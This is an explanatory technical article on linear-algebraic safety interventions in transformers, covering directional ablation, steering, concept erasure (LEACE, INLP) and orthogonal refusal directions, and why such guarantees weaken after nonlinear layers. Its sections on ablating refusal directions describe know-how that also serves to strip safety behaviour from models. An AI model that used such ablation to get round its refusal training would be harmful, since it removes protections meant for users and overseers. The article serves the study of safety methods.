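# Limits of linear-algebraic safety guarantees in nonlinear networks

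## Projections, orthogonality and low rank in neural networks

A linear-algebraic safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that an operation on a neural network's internal vectors or weights has an exact effect, such as removing a direction or leaving the network's response to certain inputs unchanged. Researchers use such operations to remove information about a protected attribute from a model, make it refuse more or fewer requests, correct a stored fact, or keep later training from weakening safe behaviour. The mathematics is old and undisputed, but it concerns linear maps, and a neural network alternates linear maps with nonlinear steps dozens of times. Extending a proof about one layer to the whole network therefore requires a further argument.

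### The residual stream and its nonlinear steps

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and then keeps one running vector per token position, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds something. The vector at a given layer and token position, for a given input, is an *activation*. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out one layer of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in four lines, with h for the residual stream:

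    a  = Attention(Norm(h))
    h′ = h + a
    m  = MLP(Norm(h′))
    h″ = h′ + m

Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

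Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication and addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which worked out the residual-stream picture, describes the stream's "deeply linear structure". Each layer takes its input through a linear map and adds its output through another, but the computation in between is not linear. A linear map f satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and doubling its input doubles its output. Three parts of the transformer do not meet these conditions.

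- The MLP's activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 1 and −1 separately it gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1; applied to their sum it gives 0.
- The softmax in attention. An attention head scores other token positions and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Double the scores and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02.
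- Normalisation. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) come out identical.

Multiplying activations together is also a nonlinear operation. Attention computes its scores by multiplying one activation with another, and many MLPs multiply two of their intermediate results.

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head is linear once its attention weights are held constant. This is a large part of why the linear picture works as well as it does. To keep the analysis clear, they spend most of the paper on models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They also leave out normalisation because it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, up to a variable scaling. That scaling depends on the activation, which makes normalisation nonlinear.

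Some newer models have several parallel streams instead of a single running vector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that blend these streams into one input for each layer and spread the layer's output back over all of them. Several recent language models use a simplified form of this design, according to *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. The algebra for removing a direction is easy to adapt. The blend is a weighted sum of the streams, so removing the direction from every stream also removes it from the blend, though removing it from only one stream does not guarantee this.

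### Directions, projections and rank

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the definitions. Let the activation be h = (1, 3).

A *direction* is a vector of length one, such as v = (0.6, 0.8). The *inner product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For h = (1, 3), ⟨h, v⟩ = 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3. The inner product of a vector with a direction is the vector's coordinate along that direction. Two vectors are *orthogonal* when their inner product is zero, as with v and u = (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinate of h along u is 1, so h = 3v + 1u.

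A *projection* is a linear map that gives the same result when applied twice as when applied once. The most important one here is P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and vvᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of v. In our example, P has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It removes the 3v from h and leaves the 1u unchanged, so Ph = (−0.8, 0.6). Because P is symmetric, the projection is *orthogonal*, and it makes the smallest change to h that brings the coordinate along v to zero. Applying P to activations while a model runs is called *directional ablation*.

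An *oblique* projection takes the inner product with one vector and subtracts that multiple of another. Take w = (1, 0.5), whose inner product with v is 1, and let Q = I − vwᵀ. The inner product of h with w is 2.5, so Q subtracts 2.5v and leaves (−0.5, 1). The result has inner product zero with w, but its coordinate along v is 0.5. Both P and Q "remove v" in the sense that they send v to zero, but they make different inner products zero, so a reader of a safety claim needs to know which projection was used.

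The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits any matrix into three steps, which the course notes *The Singular-Value Decomposition* (2019) describe as a rotation, a scaling of each axis, and another rotation. The scaling factors are the singular values. The matrix M with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6) rotates v onto the first axis and u onto the second, then stretches the first axis by 3 and the second by 1. Its last rotation does nothing. So M sends h = 3v + u to (9, 1).

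Setting the second singular value of M to zero gives a new matrix, N, with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (0, 0). N sends h to (9, 0), removing the component of h along u. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero make up its *null space*, here all multiples of u. The number of nonzero singular values is its *rank*, here 1. A large matrix is *low rank* when only a few of its singular values are nonzero. In trained networks, the singular values tend to get smaller without reaching zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Replacing the values below the cut-off with zero changes the output by at most the largest of those values times the length of the input. For the change from M to N, that largest value is 1.

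Orthogonality depends on the coordinates. Stretching the first axis by two turns v into (1.2, 0.8) and u into (−1.6, 0.6). Their inner product is then −1.44, so they are no longer orthogonal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that this matters in ordinary attention, where a head takes inner products between queries and keys. One can stretch all the queries and apply the inverse stretch to the keys without changing anything the model computes. Whether two query directions are orthogonal therefore depends on how the weights are written down, and a guarantee that rests on it does not constrain the model's behaviour. The residual stream does not have this particular problem, because the stretch does not change it.

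### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this matters for safety only if directions in activation space have meaning. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that many concepts correspond to such directions, and that the coordinate along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea grew out of word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, states the hypothesis in the form that most methods assume, in which an activation is the sum of a multiple of the concept's direction and a part orthogonal to it, and one can change the multiple without changing the orthogonal part.

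In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all of a network's features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Neither version implies that the directions are orthogonal, and they can't all be orthogonal if a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

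The evidence varies with the test and the concept chosen. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues used probes (small classifiers trained on activations) to recover the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". The network and the games were the same, and the researchers had first looked for the wrong concept.

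Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, call a concept linearly encoded if flipping it, with all else equal, always moves the representation in the same direction. In a simplified model where every concept is on or off, they proved that gradient descent pushes the output vectors toward this arrangement, at least when the context vectors are held fixed. Lee and colleagues object that such results cover only the last layer, just before the model's output. Experimenters mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers (the fifteenth of 28, in one broad comparison), and nobody has a good explanation of why. The theorems therefore do not support interventions in the middle layers, where people actually make them.

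Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity must name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They also distinguish between information being present in an activation, which a probe can show, and the rest of the network using it, which only an intervention can test. This distinction matters a good deal for safety. Yao and colleagues add that a vector to add, a probe to read with and a subspace to project out are different mathematical objects, even when a program stores them as the same list of numbers. Their example is Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, which adds a vector at its full length in one experiment, projects out the same vector's direction in another, and presents both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are sound, but the vector's length matters only to the first.

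### Four families of method

The methods built on the hypothesis fall into four families, and each has its own exact fact.

*Concept erasure* changes activations to prevent anyone from predicting a chosen attribute from them. Its simplest form is the projection P, which sets the coordinate along v to zero for every input. More careful versions, such as the one behind the LEACE theorem, rule out every linear predictor of the attribute.

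*Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. If the steering vector is 2v, the coordinate along v increases by exactly 2 and the coordinate along any orthogonal direction doesn't change. Braun notes that the method is attractive because it usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged.

*Null-space methods* change a weight matrix W by adding a matrix that sends certain input vectors to zero, so the outputs for those inputs stay the same. Suppose the added matrix is N from above. N sends the input (−4, 3), a multiple of u, to zero, so its output is unchanged, but the output for the nearby input (−4, 4) shifts by (2.4, 0).

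*Low-rank protection* assumes that safety behaviour depends on a few directions in the weights or activations. A developer finds candidate directions, often with an SVD, keeps those with the largest singular values, and blocks later updates from changing anything along them. Algebra guarantees that such an update has no component in the protected subspace, but it is a hypothesis about the network that this subspace contains the safety behaviour.

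### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Since each family comes with a true theorem, asking whether the guarantee is correct does not get one far. These questions do more:

1. Which quantity does the method fix?
2. At which *intervention site*, meaning which layer and token position, or which weight matrix?
3. For which inputs?
4. Against which later computation, or which adversary?

The first three are close to what Lee and colleagues require of any claim about linear representations. P and Q illustrate why the quantity needs stating. The site matters partly because it determines how much computation is still to come, and that computation may respond to the intervention. When Csordás and colleagues made Llama 3.1 70B skip single layers on ten school mathematics problems, skipping one in the first half changed what later layers computed much more than skipping one in the second half.

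The projection P zeroes the coordinate along v for every possible input. But v came from a dataset, perhaps a few hundred pairs of prompts, so the evidence that v represents refusal or gender covers only similar inputs. People often conflate the scope of these two claims.

The fourth question goes furthest beyond the algebra, because safety depends on the model's outputs and on people who may be trying to get harmful ones. A guarantee might hold against a linear probe at the same layer but fail against the next MLP, or hold for the released model but fail once someone fine-tunes it. For example, a developer can prove that applying P = I − vvᵀ after layer 12 to project out a "weapons" direction v leaves that coordinate at zero for every prompt. The model may still explain how to build a bomb, because layer 13 takes all the remaining coordinates as input and adds a new vector that P does not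 constrain.

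## Orthogonal directions after the next nonlinear layer

If v and r are orthogonal directions in the residual stream, ablating v doesn't change the activation's coordinate along r. Ablation replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v·h is the inner product, and the subtracted term has no component along r because r·v = 0. Removing a "refusal" direction therefore preserves the coordinate along an orthogonal "harmfulness" direction at the intervention site, but it can change that coordinate one layer later.

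### Two small examples

Suppose an activation h has coordinate 1 along both v and r, and the next layer's only effect is to add ReLU(h_v + h_r − 1) to the r coordinate. Without ablation, the ReLU outputs 1, so the r coordinate becomes 2. Ablating v sets h_v to 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the r coordinate stays at 1. Ablating v therefore halves the r coordinate after the layer, even though it doesn't change the r coordinate before the layer.

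Normalisation has a similar effect, even without trained weights. Scaled to unit length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we ablate v before normalising, we get (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1), so the r coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1.0. In general, if v accounts for a share s of the activation's squared length, ablating it multiplies every orthogonal coordinate by 1/√(1 − s) after normalisation. In this example s is 0.36 and the factor is 1.25. With a share of 1% the factor would be about 1.005, so the effect only matters for directions that make up a sizeable part of the activation.

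A linear layer with matrix M could also map v to an output with a component along r. But one can calculate r·Mv once, and if it is zero, ablating v will never change the layer's output along r. The ReLU layer has no such check, because the effect of ablating v depends on the activation. At h = (0.5, 0.4), the sum is −0.1, so the ReLU gives zero with or without v, and the ablation doesn't change the output along r. Someone who tested only inputs like this one would wrongly conclude that the directions are independent.

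### The Jacobian and the remainder

The *Jacobian* of a layer F at an activation h is the matrix J(h) of its partial derivatives, which give the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For a change δ in the activation,

    F(h + δ) = F(h) + J(h)δ + remainder

Directional ablation changes the activation h by δ = −(v·h)v. A transformer layer adds F(h) to the residual stream, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of the whole step as I + J(h), where J is the Jacobian of F. When r is orthogonal to v, r·δ = 0, so the identity term does not change the r coordinate. Orthogonality does not constrain r·J(h)δ or the higher-order remainder.

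In the normalisation example, the entry of J that links v to r is −0.096 at (3, 4). Multiplying it by the change of −3 in v gives a predicted rise of 0.288 in r. The true rise is 0.2, so the remainder is −0.088. The linear approximation has the right sign but overestimates the rise by 44%.

If the second derivative of F is bounded by a constant Λ on the line segment from h to h + δ, the remainder is at most ½Λ‖δ‖². Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, proves a bound of this kind for an attention head whose output goes into the MLP of the same layer, and calculates Λ from the trained weights. Khemais describes the whole interaction between head and MLP as second order, but the formula also contains the first-order term Jδ. That term shrinks in proportion to δ, and only the remainder shrinks with its square, so halving the perturbation roughly halves the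 side effect.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) recommends keeping interventions small so that the linear approximation stays accurate. That works for steering, where the developer chooses the length of the added vector. But ablation removes whatever coordinate the input produces, which may be large.

The bounds are also very loose, so they prove that the remainder is finite but not that it is small. On five small transformers, Khemais's value for Λ was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. Khemais also derived the Jacobian of an attention head when one earlier token changes. It has one term for the changed content that the head copies and another for the changed attention weight. Elhage and colleagues held the attention weights constant, which removes the second term. At 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, the bound Khemais derived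 from this Jacobian always held, but it was 12 to 111 times too large when calculated from the actual activations and typically about 170,000 times too large when calculated from the weights alone.

This problem gets worse with depth. For ablations at two different layers, Khemais separates each layer's own effect from a cross-layer remainder, and gives an exact integral for that remainder but no usable bound. The companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), explains that bounding is difficult because each further layer multiplies the bound by a factor that is not guaranteed to be below one. With a factor of 1.5 per layer, the bound grows more than 3,000-fold over 20 layers, regardless of how the actual perturbation changes.

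### Where a ReLU network is exactly linear

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the bound above does not cover it there. Everywhere else, each unit is either on, with derivative one, or off, with derivative zero. The layer's Jacobian is DW, where W is the weight matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of these derivatives; *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) gives the derivation. As long as no unit switches, D does not change, so the layer is exactly linear apart from a constant and the remainder is zero. The activations that share one pattern of on and off units form an *activation region*.

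In our example, the boundary between regions is the line h_v + h_r = 1. Ablating v from (1, 1) moves the activation exactly to the boundary, so the linear prediction is correct. Ablating v from (1, 0.5) moves it across the boundary. The Jacobian predicts that r will fall from 1 to 0, but the unit switches off halfway through the ablation and r stops at 0.5.

Real interventions probably cross a great many boundaries. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and ran the rest of the model from each point. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign along the way. (These models use smooth gates instead of ReLU, so a sign change is only a stand-in for a region boundary.)

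Most of those crossings had little effect on the output. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output stayed nearly flat, jumped once, and was flat again. For closely similar prompts, it changed roughly linearly. The jumps were generally sharper in larger models and after longer training, though Gemma models were an exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds on earlier work reporting that the flat stretches also become more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. Side effects can therefore be much smaller than the worst case. However, finding no effect from one perturbation is only weak evidence that a slightly larger one will have none, because the larger one may be on the other side of a jump.

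*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) turns the whole model into a linear map for one input by freezing the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at the values they take on that input. The map reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But it is valid only at that exact input, not in its neighbourhood, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of an ablation, which moves the activation away from that point. In the normalisation example, freezing the factor at 1/5 gives r = 4/5 after the ablation, so the frozen map predicts no side effect, while the real value is 1.0.

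### Four meanings of "independent"

People use "independent" for at least four different relations between v and r.

| Relation | What it depends on | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | The two vectors | r·v = 0 |
| Zero correlation | The vectors and a set of inputs | v·h and r·h have no linear trend |
| Statistical independence | The vectors and a set of inputs | Knowing v·h does not help to predict r·h |
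| Independence under intervention | The vectors, the inputs and the later layers | Changing v·h has no effect on r afterwards |

Statistical independence implies zero correlation. None of the other implications holds in general.

The coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere lie along orthogonal axes and are uncorrelated, but they are not independent. The coordinates x and y are uncorrelated because, for any given x, y and −y are equally likely. They are dependent because the value of x limits y. If x is 0.9, y must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44, whereas if x is 0, y can be anything from −1 to 1. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use this example to show that orthogonality does not imply statistical independence. They also construct a case in which the directions are not orthogonal but the coordinates are independent. The sphere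 example is relevant to networks because normalisation puts activations on a sphere before the model rescales the individual entries. With thousands of coordinates, though, the dependence between a typical pair is slight.

Independence under intervention differs from statistical independence across prompts. Even if h_v and h_r vary independently across prompts, ablating v changes r because the ReLU layer above combines them. Two coordinates can also be correlated only because the same prompts raise both, and if no later layer combines them, ablating one does not change the other.

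Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied this kind of dependence in activation patching, where researchers replace one component's activation with its value from another prompt. They proved that the measured effect includes an interaction with the rest of the model. This interaction is zero if the later layers are linear (up to a constant) between the two sets of activations. Otherwise, it is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the largest second derivative.

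The most telling test uses Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers and stores each program variable in its own orthogonal subspace. There was no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. There was interaction in the other 30, for example where one operation compares two counts and so has to combine them, even though they are stored orthogonally. In trained models, the effect of a component can depend heavily on the rest of the model. Patching can go from the altered prompt into the original or the other way round, and in GPT-2 medium the two methods' rankings of attention heads correlated at only 0.15 on one task. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

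### The causal inner product

As with attention's queries and keys, orthogonality at the model's output depends on the choice of coordinates. The model scores each possible next word as λ·γ, where λ is a vector for the context and γ is a vector for the word. A matching change to the λ vectors can cancel any invertible linear change to the γ vectors, leaving the scores the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training therefore gives no reason to prefer the usual inner product over others. The training objective doesn't determine the angle between the "male to female" and "English to French" directions.

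Their solution starts from meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. A *causal inner product* is one that makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues proved that, if such an inner product exists, and separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, one can estimate it from the word vectors:

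    ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Suppose their variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary inner product of 3, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0. Ablating the first with the ordinary projection would also change the second. Leaving the second unchanged requires an oblique projection. The theory also allows other formulas, because it leaves one free scale per dimension, which Park and colleagues set to one.

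With this inner product, orthogonality does give independence under intervention. Adding the right vector to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "King" over "king" the same. The proof works because only the softmax comes after λ, and the log-odds of two words are linear in λ. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves a similar result in the other direction, that a linear classifier for one concept must be orthogonal to changes in the other concepts if those changes don't affect its output. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) bounds the error of an intervention when features overlap slightly, and a toy test confirms that less overlap means less error.

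Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. All but one ("thing to part") had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. Directions for related concepts, such as verb forms, were less orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is a serious problem for the test, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so the intervention results are better evidence than the orthogonality.

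Jiang and colleagues offer a reason why the ordinary inner product often works in practice. In their simplified model, gradient descent can leave independent concepts almost orthogonal under it, although the objective does not require this. Neither their theory nor that of Park and colleagues covers an ablation in the middle of a network. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, whose outputs still pass through far more than a softmax.

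### Orthogonal refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured what happens in those layers. They started with the kind of refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had studied, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then used gradient descent to find a second direction that also affects refusal, constraining it to be orthogonal to the first. On 128 harmful instructions, they recorded the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction.

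Ablating either direction reduced the activation's cosine with the other in the later layers. The layers in between must have caused this reduction, because the shortening seen in the normalisation example has the opposite effect. Removing v shortens the activation, which by itself moves its cosine with an orthogonal r further from zero.

The same researchers found whole *cones* of refusal directions, where a cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few orthonormal basis vectors. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, checking 256 sampled directions in each cone. Their search makes the basis orthogonal again after every step, so finding five orthogonal basis vectors doesn't show that there are five mechanisms.

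Near-orthogonal refusal directions also appear without such a constraint. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two directions from harmless prompts that the model answers, one to harmful prompts that it refuses and the other to harmless prompts that it refuses. The cosine between them is only about 0.10. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces orthogonal refusal directions back to the gradients of refusal training. Neither result shows that the directions act independently.

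Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Directions v and r meet it if, at every layer l in a chosen set,

    cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, r)
    cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with r ablated, v)

where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation and the ablation applies again after each layer. They added a penalty for violating this to their search and found several refusal directions that roughly satisfied it. In Gemma 2 2B, the new direction and the original one barely affected each other. This is a real improvement on orthogonality, because it takes the later layers into account.

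The cosine depends on both the activation's coordinate along r and its length. This is reasonable because the next layer takes a normalised input, but it means that two orthogonal directions fail the exact condition at the first ablated layer unless the activation's coordinate along one of them is zero. In practice, the condition therefore has to mean that the cosines change little.

The condition also covers only the two directions themselves. Suppose a layer writes ReLU(h_v + h_r − 1) to a third direction, w, and w determines the model's answer. If h_v = h_r = 1, ablating either v or r reduces the contribution to w from 1 to 0. Neither ablation changes the other's coordinate, and if the rest of the activation has a large norm, the cosines hardly change. The two directions would meet the condition for independence, even though the answer requires both.

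Finally, a pair of directions that passes has been tested only on sampled prompts, and no theorem extends the result to all inputs. The penalty covers only harmful instructions at the last token position, so it does not constrain other kinds of prompt or other positions, from which attention can retrieve information.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests whether the order of two interventions matters. Ablating orthogonal directions at a single site gives the same result in either order. The paper intervenes on two directions connected with moral judgement, "style" and "polarity", at layers 5 and 10, and then swaps them. The two orders differed by 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs of directions. The paper reports this as highly significant (p < 0.0001). But the result was only at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, meaning that about one in twelve differed as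 little or less, so the evidence for independence is weak.

### What ablation at every layer guarantees

A developer can also ablate v at every layer, or remove it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The coordinate along v is then zero throughout the stream, at every token position and for every input. No later nonlinearity can undo this guarantee, because the projection applies again after each addition. The projection has to cover attention and the MLP separately. If a developer projects only at the end of each layer, the MLP will receive anything that attention wrote along v in that layer.

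The guarantee also holds only within the residual stream. Most models multiply the entries of a normalised activation by learned gains. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the ablated activation (−0.8, 0.6) has a coordinate of zero along v. Gains of 2 and 1 turn it into (−1.6, 0.6), whose coordinate along v is −0.48. The gains restore no information, since they only rescale what was left, but a probe that measures the coordinate along v at this point will give a nonzero reading.

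The guarantee does not protect r either. In the ReLU example, r still ends at 1 instead of 2, however many times the developer projects out v. The guarantee also does not ensure that the concept is gone. Later layers may recompute it from other coordinates and write it along a new direction, and a network may compensate for a removed component in other ways (self-repair).

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how information survives a projection. A model has two verbs, "walk", which makes up 30% of the words and is always plural, and "go", which makes up 70% and is always singular. One axis encodes grammatical number and the orthogonal axis encodes the verb. After a projection sets the number axis to zero, the verb axis still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. The only projection that removes this information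 also erases the verb, leaving nothing. Guerner and colleagues propose measuring information as if the two axes varied independently, which makes the number axis the right one to erase. But the axes do not vary independently in the running model, so a later layer can work out the number from the verb.

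## What erasing a concept by projection proves

As the example of "walk" and "go" shows, removing the direction that seems to represent a concept may not erase it. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which projections prevent every linear predictor from detecting a concept, and which of them changes the activations least. Their theorem is the strongest in this field, and most later work on linear erasure builds on it.

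### Linear guardedness

Let X be the activation for a randomly drawn input and Z its label, for example 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it is about a man. A linear (strictly, affine) predictor computes a score b + w·X. The activations *linearly guard* the label if, for every convex loss function, no such predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training probes.

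Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. The average activation is the same for every value of Z.
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

The link between the last two is one line of algebra. If Zⱼ is 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others, then

    Cov(X, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[X | Z = j] − E[X])

so the covariance is zero exactly when the average for class j equals the overall average.

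To get from equal averages to guardedness, the proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average value of a convex function is never less than the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor η and any convex loss L. Within the class z,

    E[L(η(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = z], z)       Jensen
                          = L(b + w·E[X | Z = z], z)    η is linear
                          = L(b + w·E[X], z)            equal averages

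The last line is the loss from always guessing b + w·E[X], so for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

Cross-entropy loss alone is enough to prove the converse. With two classes, the best constant prediction is the share of inputs with Z = 1. At that prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, some small change in w lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

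The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose 90% of the activations in class 1 are at −1 and 10% are at +9, while 90% of those in class 0 are at +1 and 10% are at −9. Both classes average zero, so the activations linearly guard the label, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn nothing. Yet a linear classifier that assigns negative values to class 1 is right 90% of the time. *MANCE* (2026) describes LEACE as leaving no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy, which is more than the theorem provides. This also matters for fairness. Linear guardedness gives both groups the same average score, but in this example a cutoff at zero would pass 10% of one group and 90% of the other.

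### The LEACE formula

An affine eraser replaces x with Px + b. Covariance is linear, so

    Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σxz

where Σxz, the cross-covariance matrix, holds the covariance of each coordinate with each class. The eraser therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if P sends every column of Σxz to zero. With two classes, all the columns are multiples of the difference between the class averages. With k classes there are at most k − 1 independent directions to remove, because the columns add up to zero.

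Ordinary directional ablation can meet this condition. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed Mean Projection, which projects out the difference between the class averages, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is such a difference. Once it is ablated, the harmful-or-harmless label is linearly guarded at the layer and token position where they calculated the direction, for prompts like theirs. At other layers, the difference between the averages may point in a different direction, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

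Many matrices P satisfy the condition. LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change to the activations:

    r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X])

W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the centred activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of the activation that correlates with the concept.

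Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and the concept correlates only with x₁. Then P must send (1, 0) to zero, so its output can depend only on x₂. The orthogonal projection gives (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 1. LEACE replaces the 0 with the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂, which is 0.5x₂. This gives (0.5x₂, x₂) and reduces the mean squared change to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The estimate does not help a linear predictor of the concept, because x₂ has no covariance with the concept.

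For the activation (1, 1), whitening gives about (0.82, 0.82), the projection turns this into (0.26, 0.97), and undoing the whitening gives (0.5, 1).

This is why the best projection is usually oblique. The concept determines which directions P must send to zero, but not where P puts everything else. An orthogonal projection settles the rest by making the output perpendicular to whatever it removed. In the example, LEACE has the form I − vwᵀ, with v = (1, 0) and w = (1, −0.5). For any concept with two classes, v is the difference between the class averages and w is proportional to the weights of the least-squares predictor of the label. LEACE uses w to measure the concept and then subtracts along v. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing the component along the difference between the class averages is optimal when the activations are centred and white.

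Oblique projections can lengthen an activation. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The mixture still erases the concept because both projections send Σxz to zero.

### Iterative nullspace projection

An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is more intuitive. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, projected the activations onto the null space of its weights, trained a new classifier on the result, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than chance. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They used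 300 classifiers to remove gender from biography vectors produced by BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

The condition P Σxz = 0 explains why INLP needs so many rounds. A classifier's weights generally do not point along the difference between the class averages, so projecting them out leaves some of that difference behind. In the two-feature example, the least-squares predictor has weights proportional to (1, −0.5). Projecting this direction out turns the difference (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.4). The second round has to remove that too, which leaves nothing of either feature, whereas LEACE would have kept x₂ intact.

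Kumar, Tan and Sharma found in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that probes put weight on other features, as the −0.5 does here, even in a setting designed to favour learning only the concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single Mean Projection guarded word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

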